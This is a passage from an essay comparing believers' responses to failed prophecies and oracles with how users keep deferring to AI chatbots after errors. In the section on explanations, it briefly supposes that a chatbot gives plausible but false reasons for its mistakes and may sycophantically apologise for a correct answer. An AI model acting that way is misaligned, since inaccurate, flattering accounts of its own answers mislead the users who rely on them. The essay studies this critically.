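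Kelly's article contains an answer to this. Festinger and colleagues compared Martin's group to the Millerites, Christians who expected Christ to return in 1844. They thought his failure to appear should have made the Millerites abandon their sect's teaching, but not Christianity. By the same standard, Martin's followers could keep believing in aliens, and only their belief in her prophecy matters. Kelly is right about what the book set out to test, but Gulyas's point matters more for a study of deference, because the Laugheads dropped a prediction and kept trusting the kind of source it came from.

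Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones, psychologists who work on dissonance, defended the theory in a reply to a New Yorker article on the controversy, which QOSHE reposted as *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026). They point out that the theory never predicted that belief would always grow after disconfirmation, or that the growth would last forever. This is a fair reading of the five conditions, but it doesn't support the book's claim about how long belief lasted in this case. It also makes the theory harder to test, since a group that breaks up within weeks no longer counts as evidence against it.

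As the original account says, Martin produced a new explanation within hours of the failed prophecy, and several people held to it for days and perhaps weeks. But the archive contradicts the account's claims that the group had hardly recruited before the failure, that its faith lasted, and that the researchers mostly watched. Kelly's separate survey of other groups, *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2023), disputes the wider belief that religious movements generally outlive such failures.

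### The theory in the laboratory

Psychologists have since tested the theory of cognitive dissonance in thousands of experiments, so it doesn't depend on the study of Martin's group. In the most common kind of experiment, a researcher gets students to write an argument for something they oppose, such as higher tuition fees. The researcher tells some students that they are free to refuse and tells others just to write. The theory, as most psychologists came to understand it, predicts that students who feel free will change their minds more, because they can't blame the researcher for what they wrote.

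Many of the classic experiments had only about 20 people in each group. For *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. They adapted a 1983 experiment that had found a huge effect with 30 participants, and they fixed their main analyses before collecting data. They randomly assigned students to three groups. One group argued by choice for an unpopular policy, which was a rise in tuition fees in nearly every laboratory. Another was told to argue for the same policy, and the third chose to write about other policies the university might consider. After exclusions, the main comparison covered 3,822 people.

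| Average rating | Argued for the policy, free to refuse | Argued for the policy, instructed | Wrote about other policies, free to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1–9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the policy afterwards (1–9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change in support since an earlier survey | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| Felt conflicted while writing (1–5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

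The reminder made students feel freer, but it had no detectable effect on their opinions. Students who argued for the policy were about half a point more favourable to it than those who wrote about something else. Dissonance could explain that, but so could ordinary persuasion, since people who spend five minutes thinking of reasons for a policy may find some of them convincing. Among those who argued for the policy by choice, the students who felt most uncomfortable supported it least. This does not fit well with the idea that people change their minds to relieve discomfort, though Vaidis and colleagues caution that they did not design the study to test it.

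The Harmon-Joneses object that even the instructed students felt moderately free, so they should have experienced dissonance too. They also cite two reanalyses in which students who felt freer changed their opinions more. But that correlation is weaker evidence than the random assignment, because students who minded the fee rise less might have both felt freer and been easier to persuade. The Harmon-Joneses also complain that only one of the two experiments in the 1983 article had worked, which counts against the original evidence as much as the replication.

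In any case, we can learn little about prophecy from the replication, because a student who argues for higher fees for five minutes has given up almost nothing, whereas Laughead had lost his job. The Harmon-Joneses cite a 1975 experiment that is closer to a failed prophecy, in which Christians read an article denying that Jesus was the son of God. Those who thought the article was true later believed in his divinity more strongly. But they were reacting to an article, and had not risked their careers on a predicted date.

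### What the case suggests about other advisors

One group can't show how common a response is, and because the researchers interfered, this group is a poor guide even to what its own members would have done without them. But it does show that people can give up a failed prediction without giving up its source. Similarly, a person who gets a bad answer from a chatbot may reject the answer but keep using the chatbot, or may switch to another chatbot, as the Laugheads turned to another psychic. A survey that measured only whether people still believed the bad answer would miss both responses.

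The case also suggests how much one respected person's reaction can matter. Martin recovered her confidence when Brother Henry said he had recovered his. On a forum devoted to an AI model, a prominent member or an employee of the developer could have a similar influence after the model makes an embarrassing error. Other members might have no way to tell whether that person was sincere.

The usual version of dissonance theory predicts that a forum member who chose her chatbot will defend it more than a caseworker will defend one that the office imposed. The replication does not support this prediction, though the two may still behave differently for other reasons.

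Even if the theory is right, few users of AI advisors meet its five conditions. The patient whose pharmacist corrects her chatbot knows that the answer was wrong, but she has sacrificed nothing for it and has no fellow believers, so Festinger and colleagues would have expected her to drop it. The theory applies better to someone who has quit a job on an AI's advice and talks every day to others who have done the same. Charles Laughead was in a similar position, and within about a year even he no longer defended the prediction as he had first understood it.

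## What other groups did when predictions failed

After the study of Martin's group, researchers looked at two other American groups that expected a nuclear war. Neither recruited harder when no war came. Members of one left their shelters claiming victory, but members of the other became so dispirited that they twice skipped a regular feast because nobody would organise it.

### Two groups that waited for nuclear war

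Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden described the first group, a Pentecostal church, in 1962. Its leader, whom they called Mrs. Shepard, occasionally spoke prophecies, which members wrote down and took as warnings of an imminent attack. According to Melton's *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* (1985), members built fallout shelters fifty miles from a city they expected a bomb to hit. About 135 people went in on July 4, and 103 of them stayed for 42 days, until Mrs. Shepard told them to come out. A few hours later she asked the assembled church, "Did you have victory?" and they answered together that they had.

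When members reread the prophecies, they found that none had predicted an imminent attack. They concluded that they had misread the prophecies, and that God had been testing their faith and using the group to warn a complacent world. Press coverage of the whole affair gave them plenty of chances to recruit, but they didn't try. A serious weakness of the study is that Hardyck and Braden relied on interviews after the event. Nearly a quarter of those who entered the shelters had also left early, so those who proclaimed victory were not a fair sample of everyone who had gone in.

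Balch, Farnsworth and Wilkins (1983), in *When The Bombs Drop*, had better access to the second group, a small sect in Missoula, Montana. It had emerged from a split in the Baha'i Faith, a religion founded in nineteenth-century Persia. The Baha'i Faith disowns the sect. Its leader, Leland Jensen, was a 67-year-old chiropractor whose followers believed that the Bible had foretold his coming. He predicted that nuclear war would begin at 5:55 p.m. on April 29, 1980. With his permission, Balch and his colleagues joined the sect's activities about a month before that date. They waited with believers in three shelters and interviewed 41 of his followers over the next six months.

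The sect met all five of Festinger's conditions. Roughly 150 people in four states planned to enter shelters. Some had run up debts to build them, and some had moved almost 2,000 miles to be near Jensen. He had staked his authority on the date by writing that a religion unable to name the day and hour lacked divine guidance. The sect had recruited eagerly for years, so the researchers could easily see whether it recruited more or less after the prediction failed.

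In the shelter that members shared, nobody commented when 5:55 passed. At about 8:30 a large party, including Balch, went out to a restaurant, ate mostly in silence and never mentioned the bombs. About two-thirds of the people in the shelter had left by midnight. Jensen moved the date to May 7, then to May 22 or 23, and later admitted that he had been "grasping at straws". He also offered several explanations, the most popular of which compared him to Noah, who, according to Jensen, had made three predictions before the flood came. A caller said that the Soviet Union had launched an armed satellite at the predicted moment, but few members were persuaded. When the Missoula members met again on May 16, Jensen brought a box of his books and urged them to hand out copies all over town, but nobody took any.

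Attendance at the sect's feasts in Missoula fell from about 80 on the eve of the predicted war to 36 on May 16 and 11 in late September. But attendance fell more than faith did. Some of the 80 were friends and relatives who knew little about Jensen, and some members stayed away because they were exhausted or tired of the gossip. Balch and colleagues counted people as defectors only if they had stopped believing that Jensen was the promised figure. By that measure, only four people in Missoula had defected after six months, though three of them had been central to the group. Outside Montana, everyone in the Arkansas group defected, as did most believers in Colorado and Wyoming. The researchers had only eight interviews from those three states, so they trusted the general pattern more than the exact numbers.

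The sect shows why a study needs to measure belief, attendance and recruiting separately. Likewise, someone may cancel a chatbot subscription to save money while still believing what the chatbot told them. Memory is also a problem. Some members who had presented themselves as firm believers before April 29 later insisted that they had always been sceptical, and others took months to admit how badly the failure had shaken them. Users may be just as unreliable if a researcher asks how much they trusted an AI system only after it has publicly failed.

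### Fifteen years of failed dates

The sect kept making predictions, and *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy* (Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues, 1997) covers twenty of them. Jensen made the first two, the nuclear war and a collision with Halley's comet in 1986. Neal Chase, a recruit, made the other eighteen in the 1990s with Jensen's approval, and most of these were about terrorists setting off a nuclear bomb in New York. The researchers observed the sect during four periods, interviewed members 47 times and spoke to former members.

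Jensen and Chase had an account ready for every failure. Balch and colleagues sorted these accounts into seven kinds.

| Account | Example from the sect |
|---|---|
| The prediction came true spiritually | In 1986 a "spiritual stone", meaning Jensen's message, had hit the earth instead of the comet |
| It came true physically, but in an unexpected way | Worldwide press coverage in 1980 was the "bowl of wrath" that an angel pours into the air in the Book of Revelation |
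| Someone miscalculated the date | After terrorists bombed the World Trade Center in February 1993, Chase said that his date in November 1992 had needed an extra three months |
| It was a prediction, not a prophecy | Prophecies come from God, whereas Jensen and Chase only interpreted the Bible and could make mistakes |
| The leaders had a duty to warn people | If they had kept quiet and New York had burned, they would have had blood on their hands |
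| God granted a reprieve | The sect now had more time to recruit the 144,000 people who would enter God's kingdom |
| It was a test of faith | Jensen later called the 1980 prediction "God's fire drill" |

Together, these accounts cover every possible outcome. If a bomb goes off, the prediction was right, and if it doesn't, God has shown mercy. Chase claimed in 1994 that the sect had "a 100 percent track record", and someone who accepted all seven kinds of account would have little reason to disagree. But predictions don't help people decide whether to build a shelter if no event could count against them.

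Ordinary members began to use the same ideas before the date as well as after it, which turned accounts into disclaimers, or qualifications given in advance to soften a possible failure. Before the comet was due in 1986, some members suggested it might be another test, and others said Jensen was "only a man" who could be mistaken. The sect's self-taught comet expert wondered whether God was using the comet to distract people from asteroids. Jensen and Chase didn't start using disclaimers until 1993. Before one date, Chase said he didn't really care whether the bomb came "today, tomorrow, or next year".

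Members also risked less each time. By 1986 they had dismantled their shelters, including Jensen's, and he assured them that Missoula's mountains would keep them safe. They discussed the comet eagerly at meetings but hardly prepared for it, and the morning after it missed the earth they went to work as usual. In the 1990s, a few newer members stored survival gear, and twice some members camped outdoors because Chase had predicted an earthquake. One of Jensen's strongest supporters told prospective members to ignore Chase's predictions. A former vice president of the sect's governing council said, "I think we're immune to it now."

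By 1996 the researchers found only one member who still put much emphasis on the dates. The others remained loyal to Jensen and believed in his mission, but they no longer deferred to him about the dates, since they didn't act on his predictions. Members put their energy into a choir, a public-access television show and a growing bureaucracy. The sect probably had fewer than a hundred people, yet it had a twelve-person governing council, local councils with elected officers, and formal rules of debate. Balch and colleagues call this goal displacement, in which an organisation replaces its original goal with one it can more easily achieve. More people left in the 1990s than before, but they blamed doctrinal disputes and the council's meddling in their private lives. Failed dates may still have contributed, because people don't always know or admit why they leave.

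Balch and colleagues conclude that the two leaders behaved much as dissonance theory predicts, publicising their message more vigorously after each failure, while their followers did not. This contrast is less sharp for the first failure than they suggest. The 1983 article describes even Jensen's efforts to spread the faith that summer as subdued. He issued a press release, wrote a letter that the local paper never printed and answered reporters' calls, but otherwise did little. The 1997 study also says that nobody defected for six months, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier report that most believers outside Montana had left by the end of the summer.

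Halford, Anderson and Clark (1981), in *Prophecy Fails Again & Again*, counted over 30 unconfirmed or failed prophecies in 13 months among the Morrisites, a group that broke away from the Mormons in nineteenth-century Utah. A militia killed their prophet in 1862, so no one can say whether his followers would eventually have stopped listening to him.

In Missoula, members who said that Jensen might be wrong also stopped building shelters. Chatbots usually come with a disclaimer that they can make mistakes, but a user can say "of course it makes things up sometimes" and still paste the chatbot's figures into a tax return. The risks users take on an answer before they know whether it is right are therefore better evidence of deference than how sceptical they sound.

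### The Jehovah's Witnesses and 1975

In a large, well-established organisation, a failed date can instead reduce recruiting. The Watch Tower Society, which directs the Jehovah's Witnesses, said the apocalypse might come in 1975. *It Separated the Wheat from the Chaff* (Singelenberg, 1989) found that Dutch members' missionary work rose sharply before that date and fell by a similar amount afterwards. Christianity Today's *Jehovah's Witnesses Are Killer Cult, Says Defector* reports that baptisms fell by a third in 1976. The article relies heavily on a hostile former member, but the decline it describes fits Singelenberg's findings. According to Kelly, Joseph Zygmunt's 1970 review of the Witnesses' earlier failed dates also found less recruiting afterwards.

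These results count against the idea that a failed prediction makes believers recruit harder. They don't show that the failure did lasting damage, because missionary work rose and then fell by a similar amount, ending roughly where it began. The prediction may have given the Witnesses a boost that lasted only until the end of 1975. Singelenberg suggests that dissonance may have mattered more before 1975 than afterwards. He also doubts that Festinger's theory applies to this case, partly because the Society had worded the prediction so ambiguously.

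The Witnesses kept growing in the long run and had about five million active members by 1995. Holden's *Cavorting with the Devil* describes this growth alongside "embarrassing prophecy failures" attached to the years 1874, 1914, 1918, 1925 and 1975. Religion Watch reports that the sociologists Rodney Stark and Laurence Iannaccone thought such failures had slowed the growth, and expected it to speed up because the Witnesses had become less inclined to set dates. In *How Prophecy Succeeds*, Chryssides (2010) objects to treating the Witnesses' history as a string of failed predictions. He argues that they use prophecy mainly to discern God's plan in history, and that they changed their dates more because they had revised their biblical chronology than because predictions had failed. The two explanations are hard to separate, since a failed date can itself prompt a revision of the chronology.

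Whichever explanation is right, growth doesn't show that disappointed believers stayed. An organisation can lose many of them and replace them with recruits who had no expectations about 1975. An AI company's total number of users can likewise hold steady or grow after a public failure, even if many earlier users leave.

### Whether groups usually survive

Melton thinks outsiders misunderstand religious groups when they treat a prediction as the whole religion. Members also share rituals, friendships and a broad view of the universe, so a failed prediction tests the group without removing its reason to exist. He writes that such tests "tend to strengthen, not destroy, religious groups". He builds on an article by Zygmunt, who described three ways groups adapt. They can admit they got the date wrong, blame someone or something for interfering, or claim the prophecy came true at least in part.

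According to Melton, groups most often end up claiming that the prophecy came true on a spiritual level, where nobody can check it. When Christ did not return on October 22, 1844, as the Millerites had predicted, Hiram Edson concluded that Christ had instead entered the innermost part of a temple in heaven that day. Believers who agreed with him became the Seventh-day Adventists. In 1814 the English prophet Joanna Southcott, aged 64, announced that she would give birth to a divine child. She died soon afterward without having a baby. George Turner, a disciple of another prophet, explained that the child had gone straight from the womb to heaven. He lost credibility by predicting that it would return in 1820, and a rival leader who set no date did better.

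In a 1999 review, the sociologist Lorne Dawson was more cautious about the 1954 study but still concluded that many groups survive. Kelly takes the opposite view in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, arguing that survivorship bias misled earlier scholars, who judged from groups that lasted, which are easier to find than groups that ended. Suppose 100 groups predict the end of the world, 80 break up within a year and leave no writings, and 20 last. A scholar who looks for them a decade later will find mostly the 20 and may conclude that failed prophecy rarely destroys a group.

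Kelly also argues that most groups in the published case studies ended, even though survivorship bias should make survivors overrepresented there. Of the five groups Melton cited as survivors, Kelly says two disintegrated immediately, one lost a great many members, and one's fate can't be verified. Dawson counted the Institute of Applied Metaphysics, a Canadian group, as a survivor, although his own source said it was already defunct. Melton and Dawson both counted Martin's group as a survivor, although it had dissolved almost immediately.

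Scholars disagree partly about what counts as surviving a failed prediction. Melton points out that three decades later Martin was still respected among people who believed they were in touch with aliens, but the people who had waited in her house no longer met as a group. Festinger and colleagues wrote that the Millerite movement had virtually disappeared by the spring of 1845, while Melton replies that there are several million Millerites today, by which he means Adventists. Both claims can be true if most of the original movement collapsed and a remnant founded a church that later grew. Jensen's sect survived if we count it as one group, but two of its four state branches disbanded after the first failure.

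Melton's evidence can also suffer from survivorship bias within a single group. One of his cases is the Universal Link, a network of spiritual groups whose members expected a visible revelation, somehow involving nuclear energy, by Christmas morning 1967. When nothing happened, some leading members wrote that a great spiritual force had been released instead. These members evidently kept their faith, but followers who quietly lost interest had no reason to write anything, so these sources can't show how many did.

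Kelly's correction is convincing on the cases he re-examined, but by calling failed prophecy "fatal" he implies that it caused the groups to break up. That is harder to show, because many small groups soon break up anyway. Kelly cites a historian of UFO beliefs who found that some local saucer groups lasted only a few months, and that quarrels and resentment over status helped make them unstable. To isolate the effect of a failed prophecy, researchers would need to compare groups that had one with similar groups that made no prediction, and neither side of the dispute has such a comparison.

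Survivorship bias is also a problem in studies of AI users. After a serious error, a developer can survey the people who still use its chatbot, and a researcher can read what forum members are still posting, but both will miss people who quit over the error without telling anyone. A better study would identify a group of users before the error and try to follow up with all of them afterwards, including those who left.

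### Whether doubters leave and the rest harden

According to a popular idea, failed prophecies drive out the doubters and leave a more fanatical core. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky called this "evaporative cooling" in an essay that drew on *When Prophecy Fails*, so Kelly's archival findings weaken one piece of evidence for the idea.

A group can look more fanatical after a failed prediction because its less convinced members have left, even if no one who stayed has become more convinced. Suppose 100 people rate their conviction from 0 to 10, and 60 choose 4 while 40 choose 9. The average is 6. If 50 of the people who chose 4 leave, the average rises to 8. To show that the remaining members became more convinced, a researcher has to measure the same people before and after the prediction fails.

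The Missoula sect comes closest to providing this evidence. Peripheral members tended to disappear first, and almost all of the 36 people at the feast on May 16 had been very active in the faith. But three of the four people in Missoula who gave up their belief in Jensen had been central figures, so the least committed weren't the only ones who left.

The evidence that the others hardened in their beliefs is much weaker. The active members who came on May 16 were the same people who left Jensen's books in the box. By the 1990s, members who had lived through the earlier failures were the least likely to take new dates seriously, and the few who stored survival gear were newcomers. Similarly, Melton reports that as some Millerites kept setting new dates for Christ's return, fewer believers accepted each one. Mrs. Shepard's followers said their faith had grown stronger, but they said so in front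 of her or to interviewers, and nobody had measured their faith beforehand.

Members may become more confident in one belief and less confident in another. Jensen's remaining followers grew more sceptical of his dates but kept their belief in his mission. Long-standing members of an AI forum might likewise distrust a model's legal citations and still feel sure it is the best one available. If praise for the model increases after an embarrassing error, the reason may only be that its critics have stopped posting. The Missoula case suggests that newcomers, who haven't yet seen the model fail, may be the most ready to act on its next answer.

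### What made the groups respond differently

Balch and colleagues explained the sect's low morale in 1980 by comparing it with Martin's group and Mrs. Shepard's church.

| | Martin's group, 1954 | Mrs. Shepard's church | Jensen's sect, 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where believers were | Mostly in one house | In several shelters linked by intercom | In shelters and homes across four states |
| The leader's explanation | Ready within hours | Easy to pass on quickly | Revised over months and spread by word of mouth |
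| Meeting the press | As a group | As a group | Only Jensen spoke to reporters |
| Other shared beliefs | Few, in Balch and colleagues' view | A coherent body of Christian belief | More than a century of Baha'i teaching |

From this comparison, Balch and colleagues proposed that members become discouraged when their leader does not quickly explain the failed prediction and act decisively. This plausibly explains the first few weeks, when Jensen's followers had little to guide them. But Balch and colleagues relied on the original account, which said that Martin's group kept its faith. Her group soon dissolved despite her prompt explanation, while Jensen's sect struggled on for at least sixteen years. A quick explanation may raise morale for a while without keeping a group together.

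When a user points out an error, a chatbot will usually apologise and offer a reason within seconds, faster than any prophet could. If Balch and colleagues are right, a quick explanation should reduce the confusion that leads people to give up on an advisor. But the chatbot produces the reason in the same way as its other answers, so the reason may be plausible but false. A sycophantic chatbot may even apologise for a correct answer. Unlike Martin, a chatbot also doesn't give everyone the same explanation, so users can't unite around one unless the developer issues it.

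Believers also seem more likely to keep their faith when they are together. In Martin's group, the people most likely to give up were those who were alone when the prophecy failed, and Jensen's sect lost the most members in the groups farthest from him. Neither fact proves that company made the difference. Those who were alone may have been less committed to begin with, and Jensen's distant followers had less contact with him as well as with the Missoula members. Most people discover a chatbot's error alone, so if company does matter, they should drop a bad answer more readily than believers dropped a failed prophecy. This applies less to members of a user community, who can find sympathetic company online within minutes.

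Members' other reasons to belong probably explain more about which groups last. Jensen's followers could stop thinking about bombs and return to Baha'i teachings, and many had close friends in the sect. People also have other reasons to keep using an AI advisor, even without a community. A woman who gets bad advice about her medicines from a chatbot may still rely on it for recipes, letters and help with her son's homework. She will probably keep using it, and may still defer to it about everything except medicines.

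Kelly adds that groups do better when they base a prophecy on an authority many people already accept, such as the Bible, than when they rely on a leader's private revelations. If the prophecy fails, believers can decide that someone misread the Bible without doubting the Bible itself. Similarly, when a chatbot cites a medical guideline and errs, its users can blame the chatbot and keep trusting the guideline. This protects the guideline more than the chatbot, because users who can read the guideline themselves or ask a different chatbot about it have little need to stay with the one that got it wrong.

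Balch and colleagues also expected people to profess stronger belief if they had to explain the failure to outsiders in public. Members who face reporters together may act like believers whatever they privately think. Hardyck and Braden thought that ridicule would have a similar effect, because it gives members a greater need to justify themselves. Both pressures apply to someone who has spent months recommending a chatbot to colleagues and now has to answer their jokes about its latest blunder, but neither applies to a patient whose pharmacist quietly corrects her chatbot.

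## How believers in oracles explain wrong answers

An oracle is a procedure that people consult repeatedly for practical decisions, such as whether to make a journey or where to build a house. They don't have to join a movement to use it. In these respects an oracle resembles an AI advisor more closely than a prophet does, since a prophet makes only a few dramatic predictions and followers may wait months to see whether each comes true. If the comparison holds, the everyday excuses people make for an oracle may predict what AI users do after an error better than the crises of Martin's and Jensen's followers do.

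The best-known case is the poison oracle of the Azande, a central African people whom the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard studied in the late 1920s. His *Bruxaria, Oráculos e Magia entre os Azande* (2005), an abridged Portuguese edition of his 1937 book, describes men consulting the oracle about illness, marriage, adultery and witchcraft. They did not think of it as a person, and they were content that it worked without having much theory of how. Evans-Pritchard kept his own supply of the poison, ran his household by the oracle's verdicts, and found this as satisfactory as any other method he knew.

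### Two chickens and a question

The poison, called *benge*, is a powder made from a forest creeper and chemically resembles strychnine. An operator, often a boy of 12 to 16, mixes it with water and squeezes the liquid into a chicken's beak. A questioner then talks to the poison inside the bird for several minutes, setting out the facts as he would in a prince's court. For example, he tells it to kill the bird if a certain man has committed adultery and to spare the bird if the man is innocent.

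If the bird dies, meaning the man is guilty, the questioner gives poison to a second bird and reverses the instruction, so that this one must live to confirm the verdict. If both birds die or both live, the verdict is invalid and the questioner has to try again another day. The Azande often skipped the second test on minor matters but insisted on it in legal disputes.

The second test is a sensible precaution because it exposes poison that kills every bird or none, but it can't show whether the poison distinguishes the guilty from the innocent. Suppose each bird has a 70% chance of dying, whatever the question. A guilty verdict requires the first bird to die and the second to survive, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%. An innocent verdict requires the reverse, which is also 21% likely. The other 58% of consultations are invalid. The two valid verdicts are equally likely however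 strong the poison is, so a valid verdict is equivalent to a fair coin toss. Evans-Pritchard found that the two tests contradicted each other about half the time, as expected if each bird had a roughly even chance of dying.

Asking a chatbot the same question twice has a similar weakness, because the chatbot may repeat a wrong answer, and the agreement would then be misleading. Kalai and his colleagues could tell that a model was guessing a birthday because it gave three different dates.

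### Why a failure didn't discredit the oracle

Contradictory answers from their poison oracle did not surprise the Azande. Evans-Pritchard lists eight explanations they used. Someone might have gathered the wrong kind of creeper or broken a taboo (anyone handling the poison had to abstain from sex and from foods such as fish and elephant meat). The poison might be too old, or worn out from use. Witchcraft or sorcery might have interfered, or the owners of the forest or the spirits might be angry.

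The Azande chose among these explanations according to how the oracle had failed. If fresh poison killed every bird, they called it "foolish" and put it away for some months to cool. If every bird lived, they usually suspected a broken taboo. If the poison had worked on other questions that morning and failed on one, they suspected a witch with an interest in that question. With each explanation, they rejected only one packet of poison or one consultation. A man who threw away a polluted packet and bought another was acting on the belief that clean poison works. Blaming witchcraft even strengthened that belief, because it implied that the oracle would have been right if the witch had not interfered.

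The eight explanations do not include a badly framed question, although questioners took great care over their wording. The nearest equivalent was the idea that the oracle had seen more than it was asked about. In one session Evans-Pritchard recorded, a man named Bamina wanted to know whether he would die if he moved to a certain settlement. The first bird's result meant no, but the second's contradicted it. One man present suggested that the oracle was tired, like a chief who had been hearing cases for hours. Another thought it had seen some serious misfortune short of death and had contradicted itself to warn Bamina.

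Diviners among the Mambila of Cameroon go further and treat a contradiction as advice to ask something else. They cover a spider's burrow with marked leaves and read an answer from how the spider moves them. Zeitlyn's *Professor Garfinkel Visits the Soothsayers* describes a six-hour session in January 1987 about a girl with malaria. The answers conflicted on whether a ritual oath would protect her. The diviners took this to mean they had missed something, so they asked whether the witch was a woman and whether someone had buried harmful substances. When two later answers favoured the oath, they ignored the earlier contradiction.

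The Azande also asked few questions that could show the oracle to be wrong. A man who was told that he would die in a new house built it elsewhere, and never found out whether the warning was false. If he was told that his bride would survive the next few years, the answer was probably right, since most brides did. Nobody asked whether he would kill an antelope the next day. If a prediction did fail, the man who had consulted the oracle could say that a witch had intervened afterward.

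Few people could compare verdicts. According to *Spiders In and Out of Court*, one family might blame a death on witchcraft while another believed the dead person was a witch killed by its own vengeance magic. Only the princes and the king knew of both explanations, and they didn't discuss them. Chatbot users who don't compare their conversations are similarly isolated.

The Azande sometimes tested their oracle's poison. If they suspected that a packet was bad, they might feed some to a bird, ask whether they would spear the moon that day, and discard the packet if the bird died, which meant yes. People do much the same when they try out a chatbot on a question whose answer they know. But the Azande used the test only to judge that packet, and never asked how likely the oracle itself was to be right.

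### Polanyi on how beliefs survive objections

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, thought the Azande showed how any comprehensive system of belief resists refutation. Polanyi (1952), in *The Stability Of Beliefs*, which he partly reused in his 1958 book *Personal Knowledge*, begins with circularity. Believers answer each objection by relying on beliefs that nobody is questioning at that moment. They use witchcraft to explain a failed verdict, and they defend their belief in witchcraft by pointing to the many witches the oracle has identified. A dictionary is circular in the same way, since it defines every word with other words. Because believers face objections one at a time, they can answer every one, and each answer makes them more confident.

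A well-developed belief system also has explanations in reserve for awkward cases. Polanyi called these epicyclical, after the extra circles astronomers once added to their models to fit the planets' movements. His examples come from politics as well as magic. When the Soviet authorities accused twelve Poles together and one refused to confess, they took his denial as a sign that the other confessions were genuine.

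Polanyi argued that a belief system can keep believers from forming rival ideas. He called this suppressed nucleation, by analogy with a crystal that can't start growing. To see *benge* as an ordinary poison, the Azande would have needed to connect several facts, but they dismissed each one separately because they had no concept to connect them. When Evans-Pritchard asked what would happen if someone gave *benge* to a bird without speaking to the poison, they neither knew nor cared, and thought it a silly waste of good poison. Yet those who ate birds killed by the oracle tried to clean the poison out first.

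Polanyi thought scientists excused failures much as the Azande did. Svante Arrhenius's theory of how substances split up in water fitted weak acids such as vinegar but not common salt. For more than thirty years chemists recorded the discrepancies as "anomalies" and kept the theory, until someone found a better one for salt. In his view, later work has often justified this kind of patience. If he is right, excusing a single failure is not irrational in itself, and the Azande must have made some other mistake.

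If people defend science and the oracle in the same way, what makes science better? Polanyi believed there were good reasons to prefer science, but that nobody could state them adequately without declaring a personal belief in it. Fennell (2026) returns to this problem in *A Note on a Passage from Polanyi Science Faith and Society* and asks what authority could establish one interpretation as superior to another.

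The philosopher Peter Winch argued in a 1964 essay that Evans-Pritchard should not have judged the oracle by the standards of science. Winch drew on Wittgenstein's idea of a language game, a practice with its own rules for what makes sense. *Understanding a Primitive Society*, a critical article with the same title as Winch's essay, replies that philosophers have stretched this idea too far. It mentions the similar argument that outsiders cannot criticise religion, which some people regard as a way of evading criticism. Even if Winch is right about the Azande, his argument is hard to extend to a patient who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together. She wants to avoid being poisoned, so an answer that makes sense only by the chatbot's own rules is no use to her.

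### How a poor method keeps a good reputation

Hong and Henrich argue in *The Cultural Evolution of Epistemic Practices* (2021) that people who consult oracles usually want accurate information too. Ancient Greek generals repeated their divinations before important decisions. If they had only wanted to raise morale, they would have stopped at the first favourable sign. The researchers interviewed 76 villagers from the Yi and Wa ethnic groups in southwest China, and 96% said that some diviners were better than others. When they asked 47 Yi adults how often divination or magic worked, the average answer was 64% of the time, and 9% of the adults said never.

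These villagers were more open-minded than Polanyi's account might suggest. They compared diviners to doctors, who also get things wrong, and many preferred modern medicine because they could see that it worked. Their high regard for divination still needs explaining.

Hong and Henrich built a mathematical model of how this could happen. It represents each person's belief by two numbers, α for the evidence that the method works and β for the evidence that it doesn't. The person's estimate of its success rate is α/(α + β). The starting values of α and β reflect how plausible the method seems in advance. People then add evidence from their own experience, what others tell them, and whether they see others using the method. They consult it if the estimated success rate times the benefit of a correct answer exceeds the cost. Each generation learns from what it sees and hears of the previous one.

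Suppose an oracle is right 10 times in 100, and a young woman starts with α = 1 and β = 1. If she hears about all 100 cases, her estimate becomes 11/102, or about 11%. If people keep quiet about 60% of the failures, she hears of 10 successes and 36 failures, and her estimate becomes 11/48, or about 23%. Now suppose a correct answer is worth five times the cost of asking, so asking is worthwhile if the success rate is above 20%. She goes to the diviner because of the incomplete reports, though she would have stayed at home if she had heard about every case. Her neighbours see her go and may count her visit as further evidence that the oracle works.

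Failures may go unreported because people remember cases that fit what they already believe, diviners advertise their successes, and admitting a failure may look like disrespect for custom. But in the simulations, people could overrate a method even when they reported every failure. When the true success rate was 10%, their average estimate was 11% if they started with α = 1, and 34% if they started with a more favourable assumption, α = 20. Each new generation started with the same favourable assumption, so the experience of earlier generations did not correct it.

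The model also assumes that people don't ask whether a method does better than chance. This is plausible for illness, since most patients recover with or without a sacrifice.

The historical evidence is weaker than the model. Hong and Henrich say that Chinese texts probably under-report failed predictions and failed attempts to make rain, but they cite other work for the details. They attribute the decline of divination in China and Japan largely to the arrival of Western science, whose prestige owed much to Western weapons. Their simulations show that under-reporting failures can sustain a useless practice, but Hong and Henrich assumed the share of failures that goes unreported and did not measure it in any society.

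### "I asked it badly" and "that was the old version"

A classic experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel shows how easily people make such excuses for an advisor that knows nothing. Garfinkel invited American students to ask a counsellor yes-or-no questions about their problems over an intercom, without telling them that the answers followed a random sequence fixed beforehand. Zeitlyn recounts that one student asked whether to keep dating a girl his family disapproved of. When the answer was no, he reflected that an outsider might see things he couldn't.

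When answers conflicted, students assumed the adviser had learned more or changed his mind, or that they had worded the question badly. Some wondered whether the answers were random, but they didn't test the idea, and they stopped worrying if the next answers made sense. Those who stayed suspicious didn't want to continue.

These excuses closely resemble the ones people commonly make when a chatbot gets something wrong, such as "that was the old version" and "I asked it badly". But the students believed they were talking to a human, and Garfinkel did not count how often each excuse came up. There is little systematic evidence on how often chatbot users make such excuses, or whether those who do rely any less on the next answer.

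Unlike the excuses made for the oracle, these excuses for a chatbot are sometimes true. A patient who forgot to mention her penicillin allergy did ask badly. Developers do replace models, and the new ones are often better. A chicken's death could not show whether someone had committed adultery, however the question was worded, but a chatbot that is usually right may well have failed for a particular reason, and its users can often check whether they have found it.

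| What the Azande might say | What a chatbot user might say | How the user could check |
|---|---|---|
| The oracle saw more than we asked about | "I asked it badly" | Settle on better wording, then try it on new questions |
| The poison was too old | "That was the old version" | Give the new version the failed question and others like it |
| Someone gathered the wrong creeper | "I used the wrong model" | Compare both models on the same questions |
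| A witch interfered | "The developer has secretly made it worse" | Repeat a fixed set of questions every month |

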